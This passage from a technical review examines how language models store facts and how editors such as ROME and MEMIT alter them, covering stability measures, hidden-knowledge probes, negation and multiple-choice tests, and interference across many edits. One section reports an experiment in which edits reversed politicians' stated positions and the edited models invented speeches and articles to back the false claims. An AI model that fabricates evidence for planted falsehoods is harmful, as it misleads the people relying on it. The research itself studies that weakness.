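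To test whether stability predicts later success, the researchers took the items each model had answered correctly in their original form. They measured stability with one type of query left out, then checked the model's accuracy on that type. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was 83.8 per cent for items with high LSS and 66.3 per cent for items with low LSS. It was 90.1 per cent for relations with high KTS and 65.8 per cent for those with low KTS. A model can therefore answer questions about two facts equally well in a standard test, yet be considerably more likely to answer one of them correctly when the questions take another form.

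### What the stability scores can show

Stability is correlated with later accuracy but may not cause it. Frequent appearance of a fact in the training text could produce both a steadier hidden state and more reliable answers. Stability also does not imply knowledge. On the mathematics problems, Gemma-3-1B had a higher LSS than Qwen2.5-32B (0.684 against 0.565) but much lower accuracy (2 per cent against 76 per cent).

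Shifts shared by all items account for 93.2 to 95.8 per cent of the squared drift, leaving only 4 to 7 per cent specific to individual items. Shi and colleagues tested whether this remainder helps predict which answers change. They measured prediction quality by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the prediction method gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case where the answer changed than to a randomly chosen case where it didn't. Guessing scores 50 per cent and perfect prediction scores 100.

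Adding the item's own drift to a method that already used the model, relation and condition raised AUROC by 1.20 points, which means about 12 more pairs in every thousand were put in the right order. The improvement almost disappeared when the researchers removed the wrong condition's shift, so the effect is probably real but small.

A related test suggests that the stability of a single fact matters less than the kind of fact it is. Predicting Qwen2.5-7B's failures from its outputs alone gave an AUROC of 71.5 per cent. Adding LSS raised this to 71.7, adding KTS raised it to 72.6, and adding both raised it to 73.3. Because KTS is the same for every fact in a relation, part of its contribution may come from identifying relations that the model often gets wrong. In the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, however, LSS alone added 1.1 points.

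How the models compare depends on how the researchers measure stability. When they used raw hidden states instead of the converted ones, the ranking of models by LSS had a correlation of only 0.47 with the original ranking. They also measured only the final layers, where Wang and colleagues found that hidden states become language-specific. Some of the drift between languages may therefore come from the model preparing to write a different word for the same answer.

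Shi and colleagues chose these layers partly based on an intervention. They ran a reworded question and replaced the hidden state at its last token with the state from the original question. In the final quarter of the layers, this recovered the right answer in 87 per cent of cases, compared with only 7 per cent when the replacement state came from a different fact with the same relation. Between 40 and 50 per cent of the way through the layers, the two kinds of replacement did about equally well, at 38 and 36 per cent.

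This fits the two-stage account of recall, in which information about the subject reaches the last token only after several layers. At the earlier depth, replacing the last token's state with one from another fact presumably does little harm because attention can still retrieve the right attributes from the subject's token. The result in the final layers is strong evidence that the states there encode the specific answer. But the model has already retrieved the answer by that point, so copying the state just copies the retrieved answer. It doesn't show where the weights store the fact, or whether the model could have retrieved it from the reworded question.

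### A stability-aware method for editing

Shi and colleagues also used the idea of stability to improve knowledge editing. Their method, LatentDPO, works with existing editors such as ROME and the multi-fact editor MEMIT. For each edit, it either keeps the editor's result unchanged or adds a correction to the model's hidden state whenever a prompt is close enough in meaning to the edited fact. A small program learns to make this choice using 14 features, including simplified versions of LSS and KTS.

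They tested it on 1,998 edits in two older models, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 2-7B. With ROME, generalisation rose from 73.7 to 80.5 per cent in GPT-2 XL and from 67.4 to 75.8 per cent in LLaMA 2. With MEMIT, it rose from 38.9 to 55.0 per cent in GPT-2 XL and from 54.2 to 69.2 per cent in LLaMA 2. Efficacy with MEMIT also increased by almost 15 points in both models. Specificity fell by about 1 point or less.

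These gains are useful, but they may not come from the focus on stability. Shi and colleagues compared the editor alone with a combined method that adds a correction fitted to 100 prompts for each fact. That correction might improve performance on new wordings regardless of which features the program used to decide when to apply it. It also changes hidden states as the model runs, so the fact stored in the weights stays as the editor left it.

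### Facts a model encodes but does not state

A model may rank the right answer highly inside its layers and still give a wrong one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, call this hidden knowledge and define knowledge of a question as

K = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

The answers can be ranked using the model's outputs, by the probability that it writes each answer or calls it true. They can also be ranked by a probe that reads the model's hidden state after it has processed the question and a proposed answer. If the probe gives a higher K than every output-based method, the model has hidden knowledge by this definition.

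One test question asks which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. The candidates included two right answers and four wrong ones, making eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by how likely Gemma 2 9B was to write them put the right answer first in three pairs. Ranking them by whether the model judged them true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight. The model never wrote "Volvo Buses", a correct answer, in 1,000 attempts.

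Gekhman and colleagues asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe's K was higher than the best outside score by 40 per cent on average, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. For 7.2 per cent of questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave it a probability below 1 per cent, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong answer.

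This is evidence that a model's weights can hold more information than its answers show. But the probe uses a hidden state that the model computes from both the question and the answer. Reading "Volvo Buses" may retrieve an association that the question alone does not, just as a person can recognise a name without being able to recall it. Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording for each question because the experiment was expensive, so they did not test whether hidden knowledge survives rewording.

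### How stable is the marker of truth?

Probes of this kind are useful only if hidden states represent truth consistently. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) presented evidence that larger models have linear representations of truth that apply across varied subjects. Later studies have reached conflicting conclusions about how stable these representations are.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, compared probes with direct questions in 21 models. They used true statements about cities, medicines and words, along with claims from fiction and claims about invented things, such as the city of Norminsk. In the direct test, they put 100 of the fictional or invented claims before a true statement and asked whether the statement was true. With invented claims, the median model stopped accepting about half of the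 true statements about cities that it had previously accepted. With fictional claims, which were probably more familiar from training, the figure was 27 per cent. In the probe test, they retrained the probe with the same claims labelled as true, and its classification changed for fewer than 8 per cent of true statements in every subject.

These results don't show that a model's internal judgement stays stable while its answers change, because the two tests changed different things. The direct test added claims to the text that the model read. The probe test changed only the labels used to train the probe, so the model's hidden states for each true statement stayed the same. The low figure shows that true statements remain easy to separate from other statements under different labels. An experimenter would have to read the internal marker while misleading context is in the prompt to find out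 whether it persists in that context.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that superficial changes to the input text degraded models' representations of truthfulness across several probing methods, model families and datasets. These representations were no more robust for questions that the models usually answered correctly.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) measured whether support for one statement survives alongside others, a question close to Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence condition. For each statement P that a model accepted, the researchers paired P with other statements x that the model didn't reject, and applied the probe to "Given x, P". P's stability is the share of these pairings in which the probe still supports P. They then challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. When two beliefs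 had equal support on their own, the less stable one shifted more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The marker of truth therefore contains some information about which answers will hold up, beyond how strongly the probe supports each statement alone.

### Missing fact or failed access

A model may answer inconsistently for at least two reasons. It may have stored the fact but fail to recall it for some questions, or it may have learned only an association between particular words. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate missing facts from failed recall in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it after reading the article up to that point. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four questions about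 it, two in each direction.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. Facts from less popular articles were almost as likely to be encoded as those from popular ones, but were much harder to recall. For Gemini 3 Pro, encoding fell from 99.5 to 94.5 per cent between the most and least popular fifths of articles, while recall of encoded facts fell from 84.6 to 63.3 per cent. Questions in the reverse direction were harder when the models had to answer without options, but generally no harder as multiple choice.

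Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in 104 statistical tests. The tests compared overall performance between two styles of wording. Overall performance hardly changed in Faghih's experiments either, so the two results are consistent. A model can get the same number of questions right in both styles while getting different ones right.

Letting the models reason before they answered recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with only 5 to 20 per cent of those they had not encoded. This strongly suggests that the newest models often fail because they cannot recall facts they have encoded. However, the researchers required models to pass only one of two tests to count a fact as encoded, but all four tests to count it as known, so some gap between the two measures was likely. The encoding tests also supply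 the original passage, so a model that had learned only to continue that passage, much like Allen-Zhu and Li's models trained on fixed biographies, would pass them.

Researchers have to change the weights to tell the two explanations apart. Suppose a model completes "Marie Curie discovered" correctly but fails on "Who discovered radium?", although it can still pick her name from a list. An experimenter could disable the weights that support the correct completion. If both abilities depend on one stored fact, the model should also lose the ability to pick her name. Elhelo and colleagues came close to this test with their masks, but a mask may have blocked only one route to a shared fact.

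Replacing the fact avoids part of that difficulty. Suppose an experimenter changes the weights so that the first sentence produces a different element, and questions in other forms then produce the new element too. The answers to those questions must depend on something the change affected, because merely blocking a route to the old answer could not produce the new one. Multiple-choice questions about edited facts make this test more demanding because they can list the old and new answers side by side.

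## Editing one fact: what changes and what stays

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights just enough to replace one fact, so that it completes "Marie Curie discovered" with, say, "krypton" instead of "radium". Researchers developed it to correct false or outdated answers with little computation. It can also test how models store facts, but interpreting the result requires knowing how the editor changed the weights. The best-known editors, ROME and its successor MEMIT, treat an MLP layer as one of Kohonen's associative memories and write a new entry into it.

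### How ROME writes an entry

ROME changes only W, the second of the two matrices in a middle MLP layer. In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe the method in terms of keys and values. A key is the list of numbers that enters W at a given token, and its value is the list that comes out.

ROME finds Curie's key, k\*, by running the model on a few texts that end with her name and averaging the lists that enter W at the name's last token. The key doesn't depend on the relation "discovered" because the model hasn't reached that word yet.

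The new value, v\*, encodes the relation. To find this value, ROME holds the weights fixed and adjusts the layer's output at "Curie" in small steps until the model completes "Marie Curie discovered" with "krypton". It also penalises any change in how the model continues "Marie Curie is a", so that the new value preserves the model's basic information about her.

ROME then needs a new matrix Ŵ that returns v\* for k\* and disturbs the existing entries as little as possible. Let the columns of K be the old keys and the columns of V their values. The task is to minimise

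‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

where the bars with the square mean the sum of all the squared differences. ROME assumes that W was already the best fit to the old entries, which implies WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Setting the derivative to zero under the constraint then gives

(Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, with C = KKᵀ

where Λ is a list of numbers still to be found. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of C gives the new matrix:

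Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

The constraint Ŵk\* = v\* fixes Λ:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The top of this fraction is the difference between the target output and the layer's current output. The bottom is a single number that sets the scale. The matrix C records which directions the old keys use most, and ROME estimates it once from a sample of Wikipedia text. Its inverse turns the new entry away from those directions, so ordinary text activates it less. If the old keys used every direction equally, ROME would subtract a table for the layer's old output for Curie and add one for the new value.

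The formula also gives the effect of the edit on any other key k:

Ŵk = Wk + s(v\* − Wk\*), with s = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

For the edited key, s is 1, and the added part exactly cancels the old output. Every other key k keeps its full old output, Wk, plus a share s of the change. Yan and colleagues therefore describe editing as adding to the old knowledge, not replacing it.

Suppose radium's logit is 4 points above krypton's before the edit, and the edit moves the difference by 10 points in krypton's favour at k\*. If later layers pass the change on in proportion, the difference moves by 5 points for a new wording with s = 0.5, and the model produces "krypton". For a wording with s = 0.3, it moves by only 3 points, and the model still produces "radium".

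Yan and colleagues measured a normalised version of this similarity in LLaMA 2-7B. Rewording the subject, for example from "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia", generally cut it from 1 to below 0.4. Adding a long unrelated passage to the prompt lowered it less, to between 0.2 and 0.9. Success rates followed the same order, with ROME's edits working every time on the original prompts, 89.8 per cent of the time with a long passage added, and 61.0 per cent of the time with a reworded subject.

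### MEMIT: several facts and several layers

With many new facts to write at once, one matrix may not be able to satisfy them all exactly, so MEMIT accepts a compromise. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, write out the objective that MEMIT and its many successors share. Let the columns of K₁ be the new keys, and let the columns of R be the gaps between the wanted and current outputs, v\* − Wk\* for each fact. In squared form, the best change Δ minimises

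‖ΔK₁ − R‖² + λ‖ΔK‖²

where the first part measures how far the new facts fall short, the second measures the disturbance to the old ones, and λ sets the balance between them. The solution is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + λC)⁻¹

When there is only one new fact and λ approaches zero, MEMIT's formula becomes ROME's. MEMIT also spreads the edit across several consecutive layers, such as layers 13 to 17 in GPT-2 XL, so that no single matrix has to change as much.

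### Scoring an edit

Researchers usually give an edit three scores, which Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, define using a question about which fictional universe Superman belongs to. Efficacy is the share of edits for which

new answer = the answer y with the highest P(y | edited question)

where P is the probability that the edited model assigns. Generalisation applies the same test to rewordings, such as "In which fictional universe does Superman exist?" Specificity is the share of unrelated questions, such as who has hit the most home runs in baseball, that still get their original answer.

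Published scores depend heavily on how researchers apply these definitions. Many count an edit as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if the model would write neither. Others score the answer token by token and supply the correct earlier tokens, a practice called teacher forcing, so a model that would have got the first token wrong can still earn credit for the second. When Gu and colleagues stopped supplying those tokens, the efficacy of a recent editor called AlphaEdit fell from 96.2 to 78.0 per cent, and that of another, UltraEdit, fell from 89.9 to 58.5 per cent.

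### Ripple effects

Even a strict version of the three scores doesn't measure whether a model also updates the facts that follow from the edited one. If Lionel Messi joins Inter Miami, he also plays in a different league and probably lives in a different country. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) defines the ripple effect of an edit as the other facts that a model must add, change or delete to match the world after the edit. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, has 5,000 edits and six kinds of test. The table shows the tests for an invented edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

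| What the test checks | Example |
|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Carminowe's siblings now include Prince |
| Facts about the new answer | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's |
| Facts that lead to the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records now include Carminowe |
| Other names for the subject | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling |
| Other correct answers | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
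| Other relations | Prince's mother is still the same person |

Cohen and colleagues tried three editors on five models of the time. The editors changed the target fact but did poorly on most of the six tests. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing any weights, worked best, although it also left a lot of room for improvement. The models could therefore infer more consequences from a fact in the prompt than from one an editor had written into their weights.

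ROME's formula suggests why. A question about Carminowe's siblings produces Carminowe's key, which presumably has little in common with Prince's, so the edit hardly affects the answer. A question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't mention Prince, so the edit can help only if the model identifies him as the founder before the edited layer and represents him in a form close to the edited key.

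A model may have learned Messi's club and his country of residence from different sentences and stored them as separate facts, much as a database stores them in separate rows. Changing one row doesn't update the other, even if both are stable. A model that fails to update one fact after an edit to the other could therefore still have had a proper representation of the original fact. Cohen and colleagues found that edits to frequently mentioned subjects led to more logical errors, as one would expect if models had stored more separate facts about them.

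The correct result of an edit is also hard to define. One of Cohen and colleagues' examples moves Rome from Italy to France, and they expect the language spoken in Rome to change too. That would make sense if Rome had been French for centuries, but if Italy had ceded the city last year, the Romans would still speak Italian. The instruction "Rome is in France" doesn't specify which history the model should assume. Tests based on real changes, such as a footballer's transfer, mostly avoid this problem because the consequences can be checked. But many editing benchmarks use invented changes to make sure the model hasn't already learned them.

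### An entry under a person's name

ROME computes its key from the subject's name alone, so every sentence about Marie Curie that produces this key receives the new value, regardless of which fact about her it concerns. Standard specificity tests would miss most of the resulting damage if their questions, like the home-run question, are about other people.

Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, tested this more directly by making single edits that reversed the recorded positions of American public figures, for example on taxes or gun ownership. They scored each answer from 0, if it didn't state the expected position, to 2, if it stated the position and gave consistent evidence. In Mistral-7B, a ROME edit to one of a politician's positions cut the score for that politician's other positions from 1.42 to 0.07. The score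 for other politicians' positions on the same issue fell only from 1.46 to 1.14. In Llama 3.1-8B, the first score fell from 1.73 to 0.08 and the second from 1.74 to 0.75. In both models, the edit affected answers about the same person much more than answers about other people on the same issue.

The word "not" causes the same problem. In "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", the negation comes after the name, so the key at "Darrieux" is the same as in the sentence without "not". The edited layer therefore makes the same contribution to both sentences, and any difference in the model's predictions can only come from how it processes later words.

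Liu and colleagues tested nine editors on such sentences. For example, an edit might change the French actress's mother tongue from French to English. A model that had learned the new fact should not complete the negated sentence with "English". They also reversed the experiment by training the edit on "is not English" and testing it on "is". The table gives the results for MEMIT on Llama 3-8B, as the percentage of prompts completed with the edit's target word.

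| Dataset | Plain edit, plain prompt | Plain edit, negated prompt | Negated edit, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 81.5 |
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 43.6 |

On the first three datasets, "not" made little difference. Liu and colleagues conclude that editing relies on shortcuts between a name and a target word, much like the tiny image changes that can make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. They say all nine methods collapse entirely on all four datasets.

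That description doesn't fit Wiki-CounterFact, where the model gave the new answer after "not" only 6.2 per cent of the time. But the new answer was still more probable than the old one in 80.3 per cent of the negated prompts. If the edit had changed the fact in the model, the old answer should be the more probable one after "not", since Darrieux's mother tongue would no longer be French.

Liu and colleagues did not test any unedited model on negated prompts, which is a serious gap. Zhang, Li and Wu's models barely distinguished "is" from "is not" after training on plain statements of planted facts. An unedited Llama might well complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French". If so, the negation test would reveal a weakness in how models handle "not" that affects both edited facts and facts learned in training. The edited models had also received 2,000 edits, in batches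 of 100, before the test, so some of the errors could come from the accumulation of edits rather than any single edit.

### The same fact as true or false

In their other test, Liu and colleagues changed the form of the answer. After editing Darrieux's mother tongue to English, they asked the model whether the statement "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" was true or false. The edit was fitted to make the word "English" more likely, but the answer here has to be "true" or "false".

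After being edited with MEMIT, Llama 3-8B judged 64.6 per cent of the new Multi-CounterFact statements true and Qwen2.5-7B judged 37.3 per cent true, although both models gave the new answer to more than 90 per cent of direct questions. On MQuAKE, the figures were 32.8 and 14.9 per cent. These figures are slightly too low because the researchers left out statements that a model accepted both before and after the edit, but counted as failures those it accepted before and rejected after.

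Liu and colleagues present the gap as more evidence of shortcuts. But in Llama, a change fitted to one word also altered the model's true-or-false judgment on most of the statements the researchers counted. A link that only made "English" more likely after "Darrieux" would not obviously do that. The model may judge a statement partly by comparing it with what it would have said itself. If so, the true-or-false test uses some of the same weights as the direct question, more so in Llama than in Qwen.

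### Old and new answers side by side

Gu and colleagues edited 1,000 facts in Llama 3-8B with each of three recent editing methods. They then gave the model a multiple-choice question about each fact. The options were the original answer, the new answer and, in some versions, "I am uncertain." Before editing, they had checked that the model held its original answers firmly, by asking each question again after showing the model a passage it had written itself.

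| Model | Writes the new answer (per cent) | Chooses the new answer (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 72.5 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5 | 37.3 |

Gu and colleagues call it surface compliance when a model writes the new answer but doesn't choose it from a list. After editing with RLEdit, the average difference in log-probability when the model answered freely corresponded to odds of more than 3,000 to 1 in favour of the new answer over the old one, yet the model chose the new answer from a list less than half the time. RLEdit and UltraEdit both did little to change the model's multiple-choice answers. These figures put them slightly above the unedited model, though Gu and colleagues' discussion puts them below it.

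AlphaEdit had no such gap, so editing does not always cause surface compliance. It changed the second MLP matrices in layers 4 to 8, whereas the other two editors changed different matrices in layers 11 to 15 and 18 to 24. Zhang, Li and Wu had found that multiple-choice answers about planted facts depended on the lowest third of the layers, which in this 32-layer model includes AlphaEdit's layers but almost none of those the other editors changed. Layer depth may therefore explain AlphaEdit's result, but the three editors also calculate their changes differently. Running one editor at both depths could test this explanation.

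Gu and colleagues also tested whether the new answers held when a passage in the prompt contradicted them. After editing with AlphaEdit, the model chose the new answer 79.4 per cent of the time, but only 5.9 per cent when the prompt contained a passage supporting the old one. They conclude from this and other tests that edited facts are much more brittle than facts learned in training. But a contradicting passage changed the unedited model's answers almost as often. When the passage supported the new answer, the unedited model chose that answer 88.5 per cent of the time, so it kept its original answer in at most 11.5 per cent of cases.

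Repeated editing provides better evidence of brittleness. Gu and colleagues inserted correct answers in the first round of edits, replaced each with an invented answer in the second, and restored the correct answers in the third. After the third round, the model edited with AlphaEdit chose the correct answer 56.8 per cent of the time, down from 79.4 per cent after the first. They attribute the loss to traces that earlier edits left in the weights. Such traces are to be expected from ROME's formula, because each edit cancels the previous output only at the exact key it uses. Three thousand edits may also have damaged the model in ways unrelated to any particular fact.

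Cao and colleagues found that even a single edit holds less often when the model reasons before answering. After a ROME edit, Llama 3.1 chose the reversed political position in 94.5 per cent of multiple-choice questions when it had to answer immediately, but in 33.0 per cent when it first had to analyse the evidence briefly. In Mistral, the share fell from 86.0 to 46.4 per cent. In one example, an edited Mistral stated that Kamala Harris supports an absolute right to gun ownership, as the false edit required. It then called this misleading and described her support for a ban on assault weapons.

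The edit changed a politician's stated position but not the model's other knowledge about her. When the model recalled that knowledge before answering, it usually returned to the original position. When Cao and colleagues asked for an answer followed by supporting evidence, the edited models invented speeches and articles to fit the false answer. The same edited model could therefore give either answer, depending on whether it wrote the answer or its other knowledge about her first.

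### How much of the old fact survives

In 2025, Xie and colleagues described a related problem, which they called superficial editing, in which an edited model returns to the old answer when a prompt is designed to elicit it. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) reports that Xie and colleagues traced this problem to hidden states at the subject's last token in earlier layers and to particular attention heads in later layers. Holmov and colleagues asked what keeps the old answer from appearing under ordinary prompts.

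They looked for weights that many different edits depend on. To find them, they used a mask, a table of ones and zeros with the same shape as the edited matrix. Each zero in the mask sets the corresponding weight to zero. They made 3,000 copies of the matrix, each with a different ROME edit, and trained one mask for all of them. The training favored masks that made each old answer more probable than the new one, removed few weights, and kept the model's other predictions close to the unedited model's.

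In GPT-2 XL, a mask that removed 10 per cent of the edited layer's weights reversed 82 per cent of 1,700 edits held out from training. In 77 per cent of cases, the model's top prediction again matched the unedited model's. Masks reversed 79 per cent of unseen edits in Llama 3.2-3B and 68 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B, though the Qwen mask had to remove 15.3 per cent of the weights. Similar masks reversed 70 to 78 per cent of unseen MEMIT edits, even though each mask covered only one of the layers that MEMIT had changed.

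Holmov and colleagues trained the mask to bring back the old answers, and it contains millions of settings, so it could have stored some of those answers itself instead of uncovering them in the model. The results on unseen facts are good evidence against this, because the mask couldn't have stored answers it was never given. The reversal rate in GPT-2 XL was 83 per cent on the training edits and 82 per cent on the new ones.

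The reply doesn't rule out that the mask learned to favour common answers, such as "French", without restoring anything about a particular person. This could have happened if the training and test facts share many old answers. The 3,000 training facts have only 236 different old answers, and the 1,700 test facts, which concern the same ten relations, have 204. Holmov and colleagues therefore tried the ROME masks on 1,000 edits from ten other relations, whose answers probably overlap less with the training answers. The mask still reversed 77 per cent of these edits in GPT-2 XL, which makes this explanation unlikely for that model. In Llama 3.2, it reversed 59 per cent, which is harder to interpret because a mask that only removed the edit, leaving the model to choose at random between two answers, might get about half right.

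The old fact can be expected to survive, because ROME's new matrix is the old matrix plus one added table. Anyone who kept a record of that table could subtract it and recover the original matrix exactly. Removing a tenth of the weights needn't do much harm to the old facts, as the worked example of Kohonen's memory showed. It is surprising, though, that one mask can disable edits to thousands of different facts without any information about them, which means the edits share a weak point.

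Holmov and colleagues argue that the weak point of edits is how they use attention. After a ROME edit in GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed about 35 times as much to the target answer as it had to the original answer before the edit. Attention in later layers then added much more to the target's score than it normally adds for a true fact, and the mask removed this excess. In their view, an edit leaves the old fact in place but adds a signal so strong that later layers attend to it too much, which keeps the old fact from reaching the output.

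Their measurements support the strong signal better than they support the excess attention. An attention head adds a value multiplied by an attention weight, so its contribution to the answer can grow because either one has grown, and measuring the contribution alone doesn't show which. In the usual account of recall, attention copies information from the subject to the end of the prompt. An exaggerated value at the subject would therefore produce a larger contribution even if the model attended to the subject as before.

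Edited facts can get unusually high probabilities. GPT-2 XL gave its original answers an average probability of 0.045 before editing, and gave the new answers 0.87 after editing with ROME. The model had learned the original facts without such a large increase, so a successful edit shows one way to produce an answer, which may not be the way training produced it.

The researchers also applied the mask while ROME was making new edits, to test whether it could work around the missing weights. Its success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent. They conclude that the shared mechanism is necessary for editing, but more than a third of the edits succeeded without those weights, so "usually important" would be more accurate.

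### What a failed edit can show

An edit to the Curie fact might change how the model completes "Marie Curie discovered" but leave "radium" as its answer elsewhere. The rest of the network may support the original fact strongly enough to outweigh a change in one layer. The editing method may also be crude, storing the new fact under a key that other questions don't produce. Or the model may never have stored the fact as a single item, only as separate associations, so the edit changed one without changing the others.

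At least some of the failures come from crude editing methods. Yan and colleagues trained a small extra module that moves the keys for different forms of a subject's name closer to the edited key. With this module, ROME's success on reworded names rose from 61.0 to 88.0 per cent for rewordings the module was trained on, and from 62.6 to 75.5 per cent for new ones. The module did not change how the model had stored the original fact. AlphaEdit's good results on multiple choice also support this explanation.

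Suppose a memory stores the Curie fact as a single separate table, under a key that every wording approximately matches. An editor that estimates this key slightly wrong will cancel the old value for some wordings and leave part of it for others. The edit will then work well on prompts like the one it was fitted to and gradually less well on others. We would expect the same pattern under the statistical-coordination reading, even though this memory is exactly what the stable-representation reading describes. In ROME's formula, the effect of an edit depends on the similarity between keys however the original fact was stored, so a gradual decline isn't enough by itself to tell which reading is right.

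It is more useful to compare the edited fact with the original one on the same questions. Liu and colleagues' negation test lacks results from an unedited model, so it doesn't allow this comparison, but Cao and colleagues' experiment does. They chose positions that the models already gave. Before editing, Llama 3.1 almost never gave the opposite position, whether it answered at once (0 per cent) or analysed the evidence first (1.7 per cent). After editing, the new position usually appeared in immediate answers but usually not in answers given after analysis. The original position was therefore more stable than the edited one when the task changed.

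This suggests that facts learned in training have broader support than facts written by ROME, at least for the positions of well-known politicians in two fairly small models. That support could come from one representation that many parts of the network use, or equally from hundreds of separate associations, about speeches, votes and party membership, that all favour the same answer. Either would make a fact hard to change by editing one layer at one name.

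## Many edits: how changing some facts disturbs others

Keeping a model's facts up to date would take thousands of edits. Each ROME edit slightly shifts the layer's output for every key that resembles the edited one, and these small shifts add up.

### The interference term

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, extended ROME's formula from one edit to a series. Let W₀ be the original matrix and Wᵢ the matrix after edit i, which stores the value vᵢ under the key kᵢ. Each edit has to close a gap between the output it wants and the output the matrix currently gives:

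δᵢ = vᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁kᵢ

Now take the key k of some other fact, which nobody meant to change. Each edit adds a share of its δ to the output for k, so after n edits the output is

Wₙk = W₀k + p₁δ₁ + p₂δ₂ + … + pₙδₙ

with pᵢ = (kᵢᵀC⁻¹k) / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ)

Hu and colleagues call everything after W₀k the interference term. Each p is the share s from ROME's formula. It measures how much the edited key overlaps with the other key, where 1 means they are identical. If every overlap were 0, an editor could make any number of edits without disturbing anything else.

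Edits also disturb facts that were edited earlier. The matrix returns exactly the right value for a new fact just after the edit, but every later edit adds some interference, so the oldest edits are disturbed the most.

Suppose every overlap has a size of 0.02 and every δ has a length of 1. Each edit then shifts the other fact's output by 2 per cent of a full edit. If the overlaps are positive as often as negative, the shifts from 1,000 edits partly cancel, and the total is about 0.02 × √1000, or 0.6, which is less than the shift from a single edit aimed at the fact itself. If the overlaps all have the same sign and all the edits push the output the same way, the total is 0.02 × 1000, or 20, which would overwhelm the original output.

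The total reaches 20 only if the δs also point in the same direction. When a thousand edits insert unrelated answers, their δs point in different directions, so the total stays near 0.6 whatever the signs. The same number of edits could do much more harm if they all changed someone's mother tongue to French, because their δs would share a direction.

### Overlaps in real models

Hu and colleagues measured the overlaps among the keys of 128 facts in 11 models with up to 13 billion parameters. They took each key at the last token of the subject's name, in every layer. The overlaps averaged about zero. Most were very close to it, but a few were much larger. That pattern fits the milder case in the example better than the severe one, although Hu and colleagues describe interference as growing in proportion to the number of edits. They do not give a typical overlap, so 0.02 is only an illustration.

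They also conclude that larger models have less superposition, because kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and long tails, rises with model size. But kurtosis would be the same if every overlap were ten times as large. The trend shows that larger models concentrate their overlap in fewer pairs of facts, but not that the overlaps are smaller.

In the first layer of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, seven pairs of facts had an overlap of 1.00, while no other pair exceeded 0.13. One of the seven pairs concerns the native languages of the writers Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky. Hu and colleagues attribute this overlap to a close relation between the facts, since both men were native speakers of Russian. They expect that editing this layer to change Mayakovsky's native language to French would change Bukovsky's too.

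Spelling is a simpler explanation. The two names in each of the seven pairs end in the same letters or digits, including Mac OS X 10.1 and Windows 8.1, which come from rival companies. In GPT-J's first layer, the MLP works directly from a token's embedding, before attention has added anything from earlier words, so two names with the same last token have exactly the same key. The pair at 0.13, Windows 2000 and the Honda S2000, also fits this explanation.

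This kind of overlap should matter less in the middle layers, where editors usually work, because attention has brought in the rest of the name by then. But Hu and colleagues found overlapping keys in every layer. When they made successive ROME edits in GPT-J, the model's confidence in unrelated facts declined until it forgot them. The interference term explains how this can happen, but we would need typical values for the overlaps and the δs to predict how soon.

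### Three rings of 2,048 names

Editing one fact can disturb others when their keys overlap. It might also disturb them if facts form a connected structure, like the map in Noroozizadeh and colleagues' experiments, so that changing one part distorts the rest. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) tested this second possibility on facts they had invented in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*.

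Nishi and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on chains of facts that can be pictured as a seating plan. In this picture, 2,048 people sit around a circular table, then move to random seats at a second table and again at a third. Each fact identifies who sits one, two, three or four places to the left or right of a person at one of the tables, which makes 24 relations. Some facts were left out of training. For example, the training data might include the fact that Ben sits to the left of Ann but not that Ann sits to the right of Ben.

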